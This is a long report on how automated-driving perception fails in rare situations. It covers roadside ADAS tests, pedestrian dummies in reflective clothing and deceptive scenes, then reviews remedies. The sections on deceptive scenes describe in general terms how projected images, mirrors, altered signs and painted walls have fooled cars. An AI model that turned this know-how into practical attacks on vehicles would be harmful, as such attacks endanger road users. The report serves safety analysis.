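GCN's *Tesla outperforms BYD, Xiaomi and Huawei in roadside ADAS tests* reports that HIMA, the Huawei-led alliance that includes Aito, declined to comment on what it called the "so-called test", and that BYD and Xiaomi did not immediately respond. Elon Musk promoted Tesla's results and said the company had achieved them without local training data. Shao Mingfeng, a manager at Voyah, whose cars were not in the test, said it had exposed industry-wide problems, especially in recognising unusual obstacles, and called for mandatory national standards.

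Officials did not address the critics' objections in the reported remarks. Wang Qiang, the head of traffic administration at China's Ministry of Public Security, said on the day of release that all the "intelligent driving" systems on sale in China were driver assistance and that drivers remained responsible. The state broadcaster CCTV first described the test as a joint project with Dongchedi, then removed the reference to the partnership from its post.

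Dongchedi's test is good evidence that production systems fail in plausible emergencies, but much weaker evidence of how the cars rank or how they perform in ordinary driving.

### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

Earlier research cited by Spivey (2024) found that AEB that detects pedestrians reduces police-reported pedestrian crashes by day but not at night. Spivey and IIHS's David Kidd tested whether brighter clothing or street lighting would help the systems at night. They drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h (25 mph) towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Light towers provided an average of 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crossing.

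The strips make human movement easy for drivers to recognise at night, and roadworkers and emergency crews often wear them. For two of the cars, however, the dummy in strips might as well have been invisible:

| Car | Reflective strips | Reflective jacket |
|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | No response | Hit the dummy every time |
| Mazda CX-5 | No response | Did better than with black or white clothing |
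| Subaru Forester | Stopped in all but one run | Stopped every time |

The Honda's result with the jacket comes from Streetsblog USA's *Alarming report shows that two auto braking systems can't see people* (2025), and the Mazda's from Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025). The Subaru failed once, at 10 lux, but still slowed by more than 80%. The Mazda slowed less for the dummy in white as the lighting increased.

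Kidd told Carrier Management (2025) that the moving strips "probably confounded their sensors", but the exact cause is unknown. The bright strips may have broken a person's outline into separate shapes that the software did not recognise. That would not explain why the jacket helped the Mazda but not the Honda.

The experiment covers only three models, so it can't show how many cars have this problem, but the Subaru's results show that reflective strips don't defeat every AEB system. The experiment also shows why human and machine vision need separate tests, because clothing that helps a driver recognise a person may not help the car's software, or may make it perform worse.

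### Official tests for e-scooters and animals

The IIHS tests described here include no targets representing e-scooter riders or animals. The motorcycle target is a poor substitute for an e-scooter, whose upright rider may look more like a pedestrian.

Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, updated its crash-avoidance protocols in July 2026. The targets in its *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions* (2026) include a child pedestrian, an adult cyclist, a motorcyclist and a car, each based on an international standard. These standards let different laboratories test with equivalent targets, which they cannot do with Dongchedi's boar. Neither Euro NCAP nor IIHS appears to have published results for e-scooter riders or animals.

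Euro NCAP also grades driver assistance. In 2024, it graded the BYD ATTO 3's system "Not Recommended", partly because the car failed to respond properly when approaching other cars or motorcycles. Euro NCAP's *BYD improves Assisted Driving system* (2025) reports that the latest version is graded "Good" and that BYD has improved earlier cars too.

The China Automotive Engineering Research Institute has included crossing animals in tests of driver assistance on more than 40 popular models. GMT8 Press' *62.58%! Domestic intelligent driving has become standard* (2025) reports the institute's conclusion that the technology has improved significantly overall. That conclusion also covers dozens of other situations, including motorcycles cutting in and cars leaving roundabouts, so it doesn't show how many cars stopped for an animal.

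## Deceptive scenes: pictures, reflections and misplaced signals

A deceptive scene appears to contain an object, a signal or an open road that isn't there. A stop sign printed on a billboard has the right shape, colour and lettering, but no driver has to obey it. Some deceptive scenes are accidental, like the billboard, and people stage others to test or mislead a car.

A deceptive scene can make a car brake or swerve for an object that isn't there, or it can hide a real one. In the IIHS tests, for example, reflective strips accidentally made a pedestrian dummy effectively invisible to two cars.

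### Accidental deceptions

Many of the documented cases come from videos that Tesla owners posted in 2020 and 2021, after the company released a feature that responds to traffic lights and stop signs. Levin describes several in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon*. In July 2021, one car on a highway repeatedly misidentified a low, yellow moon as an amber light. Its owner said the car slowed noticeably but not hard, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light*.

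Another owner was following a truck when the Model 3's screen showed traffic lights streaming out of the back of the truck. The truck was carrying switched-off traffic lights, as Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* explains. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch* puts the car's speed at about 80 mph.

| Scene | System | Response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon taken for an amber light | Tesla driver assistance, 2021 | Slowed slightly | Owner's video and description; a second owner posted a similar video |
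| Stop sign pictured on a billboard | Tesla driver assistance, 2021 | Stopped fully, always at the same spot | One owner's video and account |
| Burger King sign taken for a stop sign | Tesla driver assistance, 2020 | Began to slow on a 40 mph road, then carried on | One owner's video |
| Traffic lights carried by a truck | Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot, 2021 | Displayed a stream of lights | One owner's videos |
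| People pictured in advertisements | Faster R-CNN, a research detector | Labelled them as pedestrians; no car involved | Images published by researchers |

The videos show the screen and roughly what the car did, but they don't include the car's logs, so the car may have slowed down for another reason. The billboard is the most convincing of the Tesla cases because the owner saw the same stop repeatedly. All the Tesla cases involve software that the company has since replaced, so they are weak evidence about its current cars.

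The advertisement photographs fooled a detector that examined still images, but this doesn't show that a car would brake for them. A person pictured on the back of a truck may matter less than one on a roadside poster, because a following car has to keep its distance from the truck anyway.

The evidence on reflections is Waymo's own account. The company says lidar can help its cars work out that a stop sign detected by the cameras is only a reflection in a shop window, but it gives no figures for how often this works.

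### How glass and wet roads mislead lidar

A rough surface scatters a laser pulse in many directions, so some of the light returns to the lidar. A smooth surface, such as a window, a puddle or a glossy car door, sends the pulse off at the same angle at which it arrived. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, describe two results. If the pulse never comes back, the lidar records empty space. Axios' *A puddle can throw off sophisticated AV sensors* (2019) makes the same point about wet roads. But the pulse may also hit a second object and return by the same route. The lidar assumes that it travelled in a straight line, and so measures a distance of

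*d* = *a* + *b*

where *a* is the distance from the lidar to the reflecting surface, and *b* the distance from there to the object.

If a shop window 10 metres away reflects a car parked 8 metres from the glass, the lidar places the car 18 metres away, inside the shop. On a wet road, a pulse from a lidar 2 metres up might bounce off a puddle 20 metres ahead and hit the back of a truck 10 metres further on, 1 metre above the ground. The lidar then records a point 30 metres ahead and 1 metre below the road.

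The false object always appears behind the surface that produced it, so an accidental reflection is seldom in the car's path. Software that locates the road surface can discard points beneath it. Missing echoes are probably more serious, because a gap in the data may look like open road.

Yahia and colleagues used mirrors to produce both effects. A test vehicle running Autoware, publicly available automated-driving software, made an emergency stop for an obstacle that wasn't there. They also hid a traffic cone from the lidar with a mirror. The experiment traced the error from reflection to braking, which few earlier studies did. However, it used only one experimental vehicle, and a robotaxi company's software may filter reflections better.

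### Projected images and the 2020 phantom study

In 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues published *Phantom of the ADAS*, a study of advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). They tested a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a device that warns the driver but doesn't control the car. The results are now mainly of historical interest.

On a closed road, the Model X braked from 18 mph to 14 mph when it detected an image of a pedestrian projected onto the surface. It also stopped in the middle of a road because a stop sign appeared briefly in an advertisement on a screen. The Mobileye device gave false notifications for road signs that the team projected or displayed.

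The Model X had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. It braked even though there was no solid pedestrian for the radar or ultrasonic sensors to detect, so it apparently didn't need either to confirm the camera detection. That can be sensible, because a car that required radar confirmation might not brake for a real pedestrian the radar had missed.

Nassi and colleagues blamed the training data. A detector learns to match the outlines, edges and colours of real objects, and nobody had shown it projections labelled as false. Their proposed defence, GhostBusters, uses four small neural networks to check a detected road sign:

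- **Context:** whether the surroundings are a likely place for a sign.
- **Surface:** whether the sign has a plausible texture, rather than one like bricks or leaves.
- **Light:** whether it is unusually bright.
- **Depth:** how the parts of the image shift as the car moves.

Another network combines their outputs. In the team's test, GhostBusters detected 99.4% of the false signs at a setting that rejected no real ones. A single network trained for the same task detected 97.6%.

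The test images came from the same drives as the training images, so they don't test the defence in another city or in daylight. There were also only 5,108 of them, and if half showed real signs, the rule of three puts the upper limit for wrongly rejected signs at about 0.12%, or one in 850. A fleet passes far more than 850 stop signs every day, and ignoring a real one could be worse than stopping for a false one.

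### Altered signs on production cars

Later work suggests that production cars are harder to fool than laboratory results imply. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 against three published methods of hiding signs from detectors. The methods' developers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against detectors the methods were not designed to fool.

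Of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two worked every time, but both involved stop signs and the same car. The team drove at only 5 mph in bright sun, and measured whether the dashboard showed the sign, not whether the car responded to it.

Memory may explain part of the difference. Three of the four cars still had a sign stored a minute after the team had hidden it, even when it had been visible for only a second. They deleted it once they had driven past its position. Object tracking usually drops an object within about 3 seconds after it goes out of view. A sign is much easier to keep track of than a cat under a car because the sign doesn't move.

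This kind of memory makes real signs harder to hide, but it also makes false signs persist longer. Suppose a car has *n* chances to read a sign, and a deception works with probability *p* each time, independently. To hide a real sign, the deception has to work every time, which has probability *p*ⁿ. A false sign registers if the deception works at least once, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.5 and *n* is 5, the probabilities are about 3% and 97%. In practice the chances are not independent, so the gap is smaller. Still, a car could misread a billboard for one second and remember the false sign until it had passed the billboard. Wang and colleagues didn't test false signs on the four cars, so this remains a prediction.

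### The stop-sign T-shirt

In 2024, Arizona man Jason Carr stood near the edge of a road in a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it. A Waymo robotaxi stopped completely, according to CarExpert's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks*. In one run, Carr emerged from behind parked cars, and Carscoops reports that some viewers thought the robotaxi stopped because he seemed about to step into traffic. He tried again from the pavement, and it still stopped.

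The second run weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a careful car may also yield to someone standing at the kerb facing the road. A better comparison would be runs with the person standing in the same spot in a plain shirt. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) treats the printed sign as the cause, but its summary is AI-generated and adds no evidence.

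It is also hard to say what the car should have done. Roadworkers and school crossing guards hold up stop signs that drivers must obey, and US school buses have them on folding arms. Ignoring every sign held by a person or attached to a vehicle would prevent Carr's trick, but the car would then miss these signs too, which is a much worse problem.

### Emergency lights that hide a vehicle

Flashing lights meant to make a vehicle more visible can make it harder for a detector to find. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) filmed a car fitted with emergency lights through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. They kept the lights off for 15 seconds and on for 15, then ran four public detectors on the footage.

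The detectors' confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, falling below 0.4 for three of the detectors. In one pair of images, the same detector gave scores of 0.98 and 0.03. Glare from the lights changes the brightness of the car's image with each flash. If the software ignores boxes that score below 0.5, for example, the car repeatedly disappears from its list of objects. The effect was strongest in the dark, and adding object tracking did not prevent it.

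Feldman and colleagues used Tesla's camera but had no access to its detection software, and they acknowledge that Tesla's system may behave differently. NHTSA told them it knew of cases in which driver assistance had reacted wrongly to flashing emergency lights ahead, which supports the general concern but doesn't confirm that glare was the cause.

### The painted wall

In March 2025, the YouTuber and former NASA engineer Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y at a wall painted to look like the road and sky behind it. *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall* (George, 2025) reports that the Tesla crashed through the wall without braking. A Lexus with Luminar lidar stopped. Both cars had stopped for a child dummy in an earlier test.

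Hawkins reviews the objections to the video in *Mark Rober's Tesla video was more than a little weird*. Rober used Autopilot, Tesla's older system, rather than Full Self-Driving. Viewers doubted that even Autopilot was on, so he released raw footage that showed it engaged a few seconds before the crash. If that means 3 seconds at 40 mph, the car was about 54 metres from the wall, which was enough room because it needed about 28 metres to stop.

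Autopilot then switched off just before impact. According to Hawkins, NHTSA had found the same pattern in 16 earlier crashes, but there was no evidence that Tesla was trying to avoid blame. The published video and the raw footage show different starting speeds, 39 and 42 mph, which suggests several takes. Luminar lent the Lexus and promoted the video, but Rober said he received no payment. These are good reasons to repeat the test independently, but none of them explains why the car failed to brake.

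Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, ran a fake-wall test about a week later, with Full Self-Driving on in every run. Dnistran (2025), in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall*, reports that a Model Y with Tesla's older HW3 computer never detected the wall, and Paul had to brake each time. When he then inched forward, the car registered the wall only when it was almost touching it, according to Futurism. A Cybertruck with the newer HW4 computer, better cameras and later software stopped by itself in every run.

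Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137* mentions some viewers' objection that the Cybertruck had driven in different light. Because the vehicle, cameras, computer and software also differed, the test can't show which change mattered. It does show that a car can detect such a wall with cameras alone, so Rober's result is better evidence against older Teslas than against cameras in general. There seem to be no published results from 2026 for current production cars.

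Although real roads don't have painted walls across them, the test matters because ordinary obstacles, such as a pale trailer against a bright sky, can also blend into the background.

### When other sensors, maps and movement help

The usual answer to a deception is to check it against a second source of information. Which check works depends on the scene:

| Scene | Lidar or stereo cameras | Movement over time | Map |
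|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian projected on the road | Helps: nobody is standing there | Helps: the image stays flat | No help |
| Wall painted as a road | Helps: a surface blocks the way | Helps: the whole picture grows at one rate | Misleads: the road should continue |
| Moon taken for an amber light | Helps: nothing solid is nearby | Helps: the moon doesn't grow | Helps: no signal belongs there |
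| Traffic lights on a truck | No help: the lights are solid | Helps: they travel with the truck | Helps: no signal belongs there |
| Stop sign on a billboard | Little help: real signs are flat too | No help: real signs stand still too | Helps: no sign belongs there |
| Reflection in a shop window | May show the same false object | Some help: it vanishes at the edge of the glass | Helps: a building is there |

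Stereo vision compares the views of two cameras mounted side by side. An object shifts between the two images by *fB* / *Z* pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the gap between the cameras and *Z* the object's distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a gap of 30 centimetres, a tree painted on a wall 40 metres away shifts by 15 pixels, the same as the rest of the wall. A real tree 400 metres away shifts by only 1.5 pixels, so the shift can be used to distinguish the two.

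A single moving camera can get similar information by comparing images over time. As a car approaches a painted wall, closing the distance from 40 metres to 30, everything in the painting grows by a third in the camera image, including trees painted to look distant. A real tree 400 metres away would grow by less than 3%.

The moon looks about as large as a 30-centimetre traffic light 33 metres away. A car travelling at 65 mph would halve its distance to that light in 0.6 seconds, doubling the light's apparent size, while the moon would look the same size. Movement should also expose some staged pictures. *PHANTOM* (2025) tests anamorphic images, which are distorted so that they look right from a particular viewpoint, and a moving car soon leaves that viewpoint. But *PHANTOM* used research detectors and a driving simulator, so it can't show how well production cars use movement to detect such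 images.

Maps help by showing how likely a signal is in a certain place. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a camera system detects 99% of real traffic lights and wrongly reports one in 0.1% of the places that have none. If half of city junctions have lights, a detection at a junction is 99.9% likely to be correct. If only one place in 10,000 on a motorway has a light, a detection there is only 9% likely to be correct, so the same yellow disc deserves less trust. But maps can be out of date, and a car that rejected every unmapped signal would drive through a new stop sign or a temporary light at roadworks.

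Radar can confirm that something solid is ahead. However, bridges and overhead signs also produce stationary echoes, so software may give such echoes little weight. Its designers then have to decide what to do when two sensors disagree. If each sensor independently misses 5% of real obstacles and reports a false one in 1% of empty scenes, the choice has these effects:

| Rule | Real obstacles missed | False alarms |
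|---|---|---|
| Brake only if both sensors detect something | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| Brake if either sensor detects something | 0.25% | 1.99% |

Requiring sensors to agree before the car brakes would have stopped the Model X from braking for a projected pedestrian. But the same rule kept the emergency braking from acting in the Delray Beach crash. Slowing gently is a compromise when only one sensor detects a possible obstacle.

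The calculation assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. A mirror breaks that assumption because it reflects the light reaching a camera and a lidar in the same way, so both can report the same false object in the same place. If the object is a stop sign, the reversed lettering in the camera image is another clue that it is a reflection.

### How often deceptions cause harm

No published rate shows how often automated cars misread deceptive scenes. A needless stop usually leaves no public record unless a following driver hits the car, and even then the report may describe only a rear-end collision. Futurism reports that Tesla asked NHTSA to redact whether Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was in use during crashes, which would make such cases even harder to find.

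Driving datasets don't fill the gap. *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, 2026) lists reflections and heavy signage among the conditions in Motional's collection of rare scenes. The whole collection makes up 105 of the 10,000 hours the company searched, or about 1%. It also includes roadworks, bad weather and reckless drivers, and has no separate count for deceptive scenes.

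Even a low average error rate per mile could mislead, because these errors cluster. One billboard may cause the same error every time a car with the same software passes it, and a low yellow moon may cause errors in many cars on the same evening. Repetition also helps developers, who can return to the billboard and check whether an update has fixed the problem.

None of the accounts of the moon, the billboard or the T-shirt mentions an injury. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025) classes the painted-wall test as a hazard rather than an incident because it damaged only the wall. The NTSB and NHTSA findings described above attribute no crash to a picture, projection or reflection, but they cover only a small selection of investigated crashes, so such crashes may exist.

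The closest investigated cases involve emergency scenes. In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into 11 crashes since 2018 in which Teslas using Autopilot or adaptive cruise control hit vehicles at such scenes. Fortune (2021) reports that the scenes had flashing lights, flares, an illuminated arrow board or cones. Feldman and colleagues report 16 Tesla crashes into parked emergency vehicles and note that investigators identified driver distraction as a primary cause. Glare may have hidden some of those vehicles from the software, but the cars may also have had trouble with any stopped vehicle in their lane, lit or not.

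Deliberate attacks are even harder to count. An early version of *Phantom of the ADAS* said in 2020 that attacks on such cars' perception had not yet appeared outside research. A projected image leaves no trace on the road, so an investigator who suspected one would need the car's video and detection records.

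## Remedies for rare situations and the evidence that they work

Driving more miles to collect more examples is the obvious remedy, but it is slow. If an animal ran into the path of a fleet's cars once per million miles, the fleet would have to drive a billion miles to collect 1,000 training examples. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's cars were covering over four million miles a week in February 2026. At that pace, a billion miles would take nearly five years.

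The total grows when the examples differ from each other. A dog running out from behind a van looks and moves differently from a deer standing in the lane at night. If the events divide into 100 equally common kinds, each kind occurs once per 100 million miles, and collecting 1,000 examples of each would take 100 billion miles, or about 480 years. But some kinds are much rarer than others. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common kind is proportional to 1/*i*^1.25, the rarest kind makes up about 0.1% of the events, and collecting 1,000 examples of it would take roughly a trillion miles.

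A model may need fewer than 1,000 examples if it has already learned from similar animals. Potter reports that Waymo had more than 4,000 driverless vehicles by October, up from 3,000 in February, but growth of a third makes little difference when the target is 100 billion miles.

### Why rare examples teach a model so little

Even when a fleet has recorded a rare event, a model may learn little from it. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps, each based on a random batch of examples. If one example in a million shows a dangerous situation, a batch of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including such an example.

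In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng compare training on all the data with training on only the relevant rare examples. They define rarity as *r* = −log₁₀ *P*, where *P* is the share of examples that are relevant. Using all the data makes the variance of each estimated adjustment to the model at least 10^*r* times as large. If one example in a million is relevant, *r* is 6 and the variance is at least a million times as large.

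Liu and Feng's proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the adjustment on average, and that the size of an example's contribution doesn't depend on whether it is rare. They acknowledge that these conditions hold only approximately. They add that existing methods for correcting unbalanced data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to 1, whereas those in safety-critical driving often exceed a million to 1. The imbalance grows as cars become safer, because there are fewer dangerous events to learn from.

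### Mobileye's argument about the long tail

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers, published a harsher version of this argument in May 2026. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) trace the difficulty to ordinary scenes with more than one correct answer. A driver behind a double-parked van may wait or go around it, but the recording shows only one choice. Each such recording pushes the model towards one answer more or less at random. These pushes mostly cancel out, but the remaining noise can drown out what the model learns from rare scenes.

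Suppose a rare example makes up a share *p* of the data. After *T* training steps, the model has met it about *pT* times, while the noise has grown in proportion to √(*T*/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions in the input. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

*pT* / √(*T*/*d*) = *p*√(*Td*)

To keep this ratio constant, *T* has to grow as 1/*p*². An example ten times rarer needs 100 times as much training, but needed only ten times as many miles in the mileage calculation.

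Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the frequency of rare scenes falls as 1/*i*^*β*. Halving the model's error then takes 16 times as much data if *β* is 2, and about 1,000 times as much if *β* is 1.25.

The derivation is useful, but it describes a small artificial network with one hidden layer, and 90% of its examples are of a single ambiguous type. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks do even worse. They do not estimate *β* from road data. The argument also applies better to models that imitate drivers than to detectors, because a box around a dog usually has one correct label.

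Mobileye has a commercial interest in the conclusion. On the same day, it introduced two tools for finding and simulating rare scenes, and the argument counts against competitors that rely on end-to-end learning from large fleets. The argument also assumes that the model sees rare scenes as seldom in training as on the road. A developer can change that by selecting those scenes more often for training, so the argument doesn't show that collecting data is useless.

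### What each remedy could fix

The main remedies address different failures, and few have a published measurement of their effect:

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Best published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language models | Wrong type, wrong prediction | Planning score 8 points higher out of 100 with written explanations in training, measured by Huang and colleagues on their own model |
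| Detecting any solid object | Object missed because its type is unfamiliar | Company descriptions and selected videos |
| Targeted search for failures | Missed object, wrong type | Image-search score up from 9.1% to 12.1% after training on rare labels, measured by Embacher and colleagues |
| Simulated rare scenes | Missed object, wrong prediction | Company descriptions and replays of single crashes |
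| Memory for hidden objects | Lost track | Three of four production cars remembered a hidden road sign for a minute, measured by Wang and colleagues |
| Lower speed under uncertainty | Any failure that the system corrects late | Braking calculations |
| Remote assistance | Situations the car recognises as unclear | Staffing levels and network delays |

None of these figures measures a reduction in crashes. The two benchmark gains come from public research models, and the sign test shows only that cars can retain information about a stationary object.

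### Knowledge from outside driving

One reply to the argument about rarity is that a model doesn't have to learn what a donkey is from driving data. Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive in under 100 hours. A vision-language model, trained on a huge collection of images and text, could likewise use general knowledge when driving. Its ability to recognize a donkey would then depend on how often donkeys appear in that collection rather than how often the fleet's cars encounter them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua themselves include such models among the techniques that help.

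The evidence for this reply is mixed. In the SearchAD benchmark, the best pretrained model did fairly well at finding deer but almost never ranked cats or donkeys highly. Photographs of cats are common, so a shortage of them probably doesn't explain the result. Many objects in driving images are small, and a model that can recognize cats may still miss one that covers only a few pixels.

General knowledge may help more when the system can identify an object but not what it implies for driving. For example, a vision-language model might recognise that a woman crouching beside a car and looking underneath is a reason to wait. Waymo says one of its onboard components interprets rare scenes this way, but it has given no figures for how often that changes what the car does. Liu and Feng warn that these models can hallucinate, confidently describing things that aren't there.

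### Detecting solid objects without naming them

Generic obstacle detection divides the space around the vehicle into small cells and estimates whether each one is occupied. The system can then brake for a solid object in its lane even if it can't classify the object.

Lidar suits this method because it measures shape directly. Rows of laser pulses spaced 0.1 degrees apart are about 7 centimetres apart at 40 metres, so a cat 25 centimetres tall would reflect three or four of them. At 100 metres, it would reflect only one or two, and the software might discard them as noise.

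Fortune (2025) describes a Waymo demonstration video in which a robotaxi avoided a pedestrian whom its cameras had not detected, though its lidar or radar presumably had. Waymo chose the video, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) lists occupancy among useful techniques but does not report a measured effect.

Generic detection can't distinguish a cat from a plastic bag, so it may cause unnecessary braking. It also gives little basis for predicting how an object will move. Uber's test car in Tempe detected the pedestrian as an unknown object, but its software treated unknown objects as stationary.

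### How Mobileye's Meteor searches for failures

Meteor is Mobileye's tool for finding the scenes that a model repeatedly gets wrong. According to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, it works in four steps:

1. It examines a failure and proposes a cause in words. One example is that the model has trouble with people whose legs or head are hidden.
2. It writes search queries based on that cause, such as "torso visible, no legs".
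3. It retrieves matching scenes from millions of hours of recordings and tests the model on them.
4. If the model does significantly worse on these scenes than on average, Meteor adds them to the training data.

Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a second tool, Genario, which generates realistic artificial versions of a scene when there are too few recordings. It can vary the light, the weather and the position of an obstacle.

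Ordinary training minimises the average error, whereas Mobileye's method aims to reduce the error in the worst scenario that Meteor can name:

min over *θ* of max over *s* of E[*ℓ*(*θ*, *G*(*s*))]

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *s* is a scenario such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", *G*(*s*) is a set of variations on that scenario, and *ℓ* is the error. E averages the error over those variations, which keeps a single mislabelled image from dominating.

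Suppose a model fails in 90% of scenes with a fallen rider and in 0.1% of all other scenes, and one scene in 100,000 has a fallen rider. Its overall failure rate is 0.1009%. Eliminating every failure with fallen riders would lower that only to 0.1000%, so ordinary training gives those failures almost no weight. The same improvement would lower the worst-scenario error from 90% to 0.1%.

Mobileye's three posts give no figures for how many failures Meteor has found or how much the retraining helped. The method also depends on search, and if Meteor's search were as poor at finding cats as the public models in SearchAD, it would retrieve too few images of them to confirm a suspected weakness. Mobileye has built its own index, which may work much better. Mobileye also says Meteor does not address "black swans", its term for combinations so unusual that nobody could train for them.

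In *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025) searched for rare scenarios without specifying them in advance. They cut 100 hours of European test drives into six-second windows and summarised each with measurements such as the relative change in speed, which is 0.67 for braking from 30 to 10 km/h but only 0.1 for braking from 200 to 180 km/h. An algorithm then splits the data at random until each window is isolated, which takes fewer splits for unusual windows. In a sample of 256 windows, an average window takes about ten splits and gets an anomaly score of 0.5, while one that takes only four gets 0.76.

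Le and colleagues report that the method finds rare and hazardous scenes. But the recordings were unlabelled, so they checked the method against rules they had written themselves, such as a large change in speed on a wet road. The measurements also come partly from the car's own perception software, so the search can overlook animals that the software failed to detect. Waymo's and Motional's datasets have the same limitation.

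Finding a failure doesn't guarantee that retraining will fix it. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, gives the example of a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he suspects that end-to-end models make bad behavior harder to correct, though he calls this speculation.

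### Simulated animals and replayed crashes

Simulation can produce thousands of versions of an event that a fleet has encountered only once. It can also create events that would be too dangerous to stage, such as a child following a ball into traffic. Liu and Feng describe their earlier method, dense deep reinforcement learning, which trains simulated vehicles to challenge the car under test. The method learns only from critical moments, which greatly reduces the variance. It is meant to speed up safety testing, so it doesn't directly improve how a car drives.

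Waymo's published replays of the Santa Monica collision and the dog killed in 2023 compare its cars with a simulated human driver. They don't show whether a car trained on simulated dogs would hit fewer real ones. To measure that, a developer would have to train two versions of a model, one with the simulated scenes and one without, and test both on real recordings not used to train either.

Artificial road users need to move realistically as well as look realistic. A generator may draw a convincing kangaroo that hops unrealistically, and a prediction model trained on it would learn the wrong movement. Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate behaviour in a simulator can make a car seem safer or more dangerous than it is. Koopman expects artificial data to help with unusual combinations of familiar things but doubts that it will be enough.

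### Tesla's update for animals at night

Tesla has promised an update meant to detect animals on dark roads at night, conditions that Price describes as tough. The only evidence that it works is Elon Musk's own statement.

Tesla's operating hours suggest that the company was still cautious in early October. *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) notes that the Austin service ran until midnight when it opened in June 2025. Even after Tesla extended the hours to 11 pm, the service closed an hour earlier than at launch.

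Lambert argues that lidar is the answer. According to Potter, Musk replied that cameras "can see very well in the dark" when the AI does "the photon count". Musk presumably means that the model uses the sensor's raw brightness readings instead of a processed picture.

Software can make a faint object easier to detect by adding together the light from many pixels. If a pixel collects *N* photons on average, the count varies randomly by about √*N*. Suppose a grey kitten reflects 10% less light than the road, and each pixel collects about 100 photons. The difference is 10 photons, no larger than the random variation. If the kitten covers 100 pixels and the software adds them together, the difference is 1,000 photons and the variation is only 100, so the kitten stands out.

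A distant kitten covers few pixels, and combining several frames is harder when the kitten or the car is moving. If the kitten's fur reflects exactly as much light as the road, a camera can't distinguish them by counting photons, although a shadow or bright eyes might still reveal the kitten. Lidar avoids these problems but doesn't prevent every strike. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radars, according to Potter. Several of the company's known animal strikes happened late at night, and some of those animals ran out too late for any sensor to help.

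Potter reports that NHTSA is investigating 3.2 million Teslas over crashes involving Full Self-Driving in poor visibility. The findings could be better evidence than either company's statements, although the investigation concerns supervised cars and may provide little information about animals.

### Remembering hidden objects and slowing down

Better memory could have saved KitKat, but the software needs a rule for how long to wait. If half of all cats that hide under a stopped car slipped away unseen within 30 seconds, there would still be a 56% chance after 25 seconds that the cat was there. The chance would fall below 5% after a little over two minutes. A parked robotaxi could wait that long, but one in a traffic lane would block the road. The software could instead track the declining probability that the cat is still there and ask someone to check before the car moves. Zoox's 2025 update,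 which made its cars less likely to move near a vulnerable road user, may be based on a similar idea.

Slowing down is useful because it doesn't require the software to know what is wrong. Koopman once saw a person at the side of a road and a dog in the middle, standing on its hind legs. He slowed because something seemed odd, and then realised that the dog was straining against a cable leash too thin to see. If he had driven between them, his car would have caught the leash.

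Under the braking assumptions used earlier for animals, slowing from 25 to 20 mph shortens the stopping distance from about 12 metres to 8. The slower speed adds less than five seconds over a 200-metre block. But a car that slowed beside every parked van would lose much more time and might frustrate the drivers behind. Robotaxi companies could measure the benefit by comparing strikes and close calls on streets where their cars use different speeds.

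A system can slow down in response to uncertainty only if it can detect it. Koopman says machine-learning models tend to be overconfident in unusual situations, which is also his main concern about remote assistance.

### Koopman's case for remote assistance

Remote assistants are people who answer a vehicle's questions from a distance, such as whether a traffic light is red. Koopman argues that there are too many rare situations to train for, so companies already depend on these people for common sense. In his view, most robotaxi services couldn't operate safely without them.

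He sets four conditions for the arrangement to work. The car has to request help when it needs it. The assistant has to understand the scene, including what happened before the call. The assistant needs enough time and control to solve the problem. The company has to keep assistants' mistakes rare, because the car may be unable to detect them.

As an invented example, suppose a car asks a remote assistant for help in 60% of the situations it would otherwise get wrong. If the assistant has enough time in 80% of those calls and then gives the right answer 95% of the time, remote assistance prevents about 46% of the errors. Even perfect assistants with unlimited time would prevent only 60%, because the car wouldn't ask for help with the other 40%.

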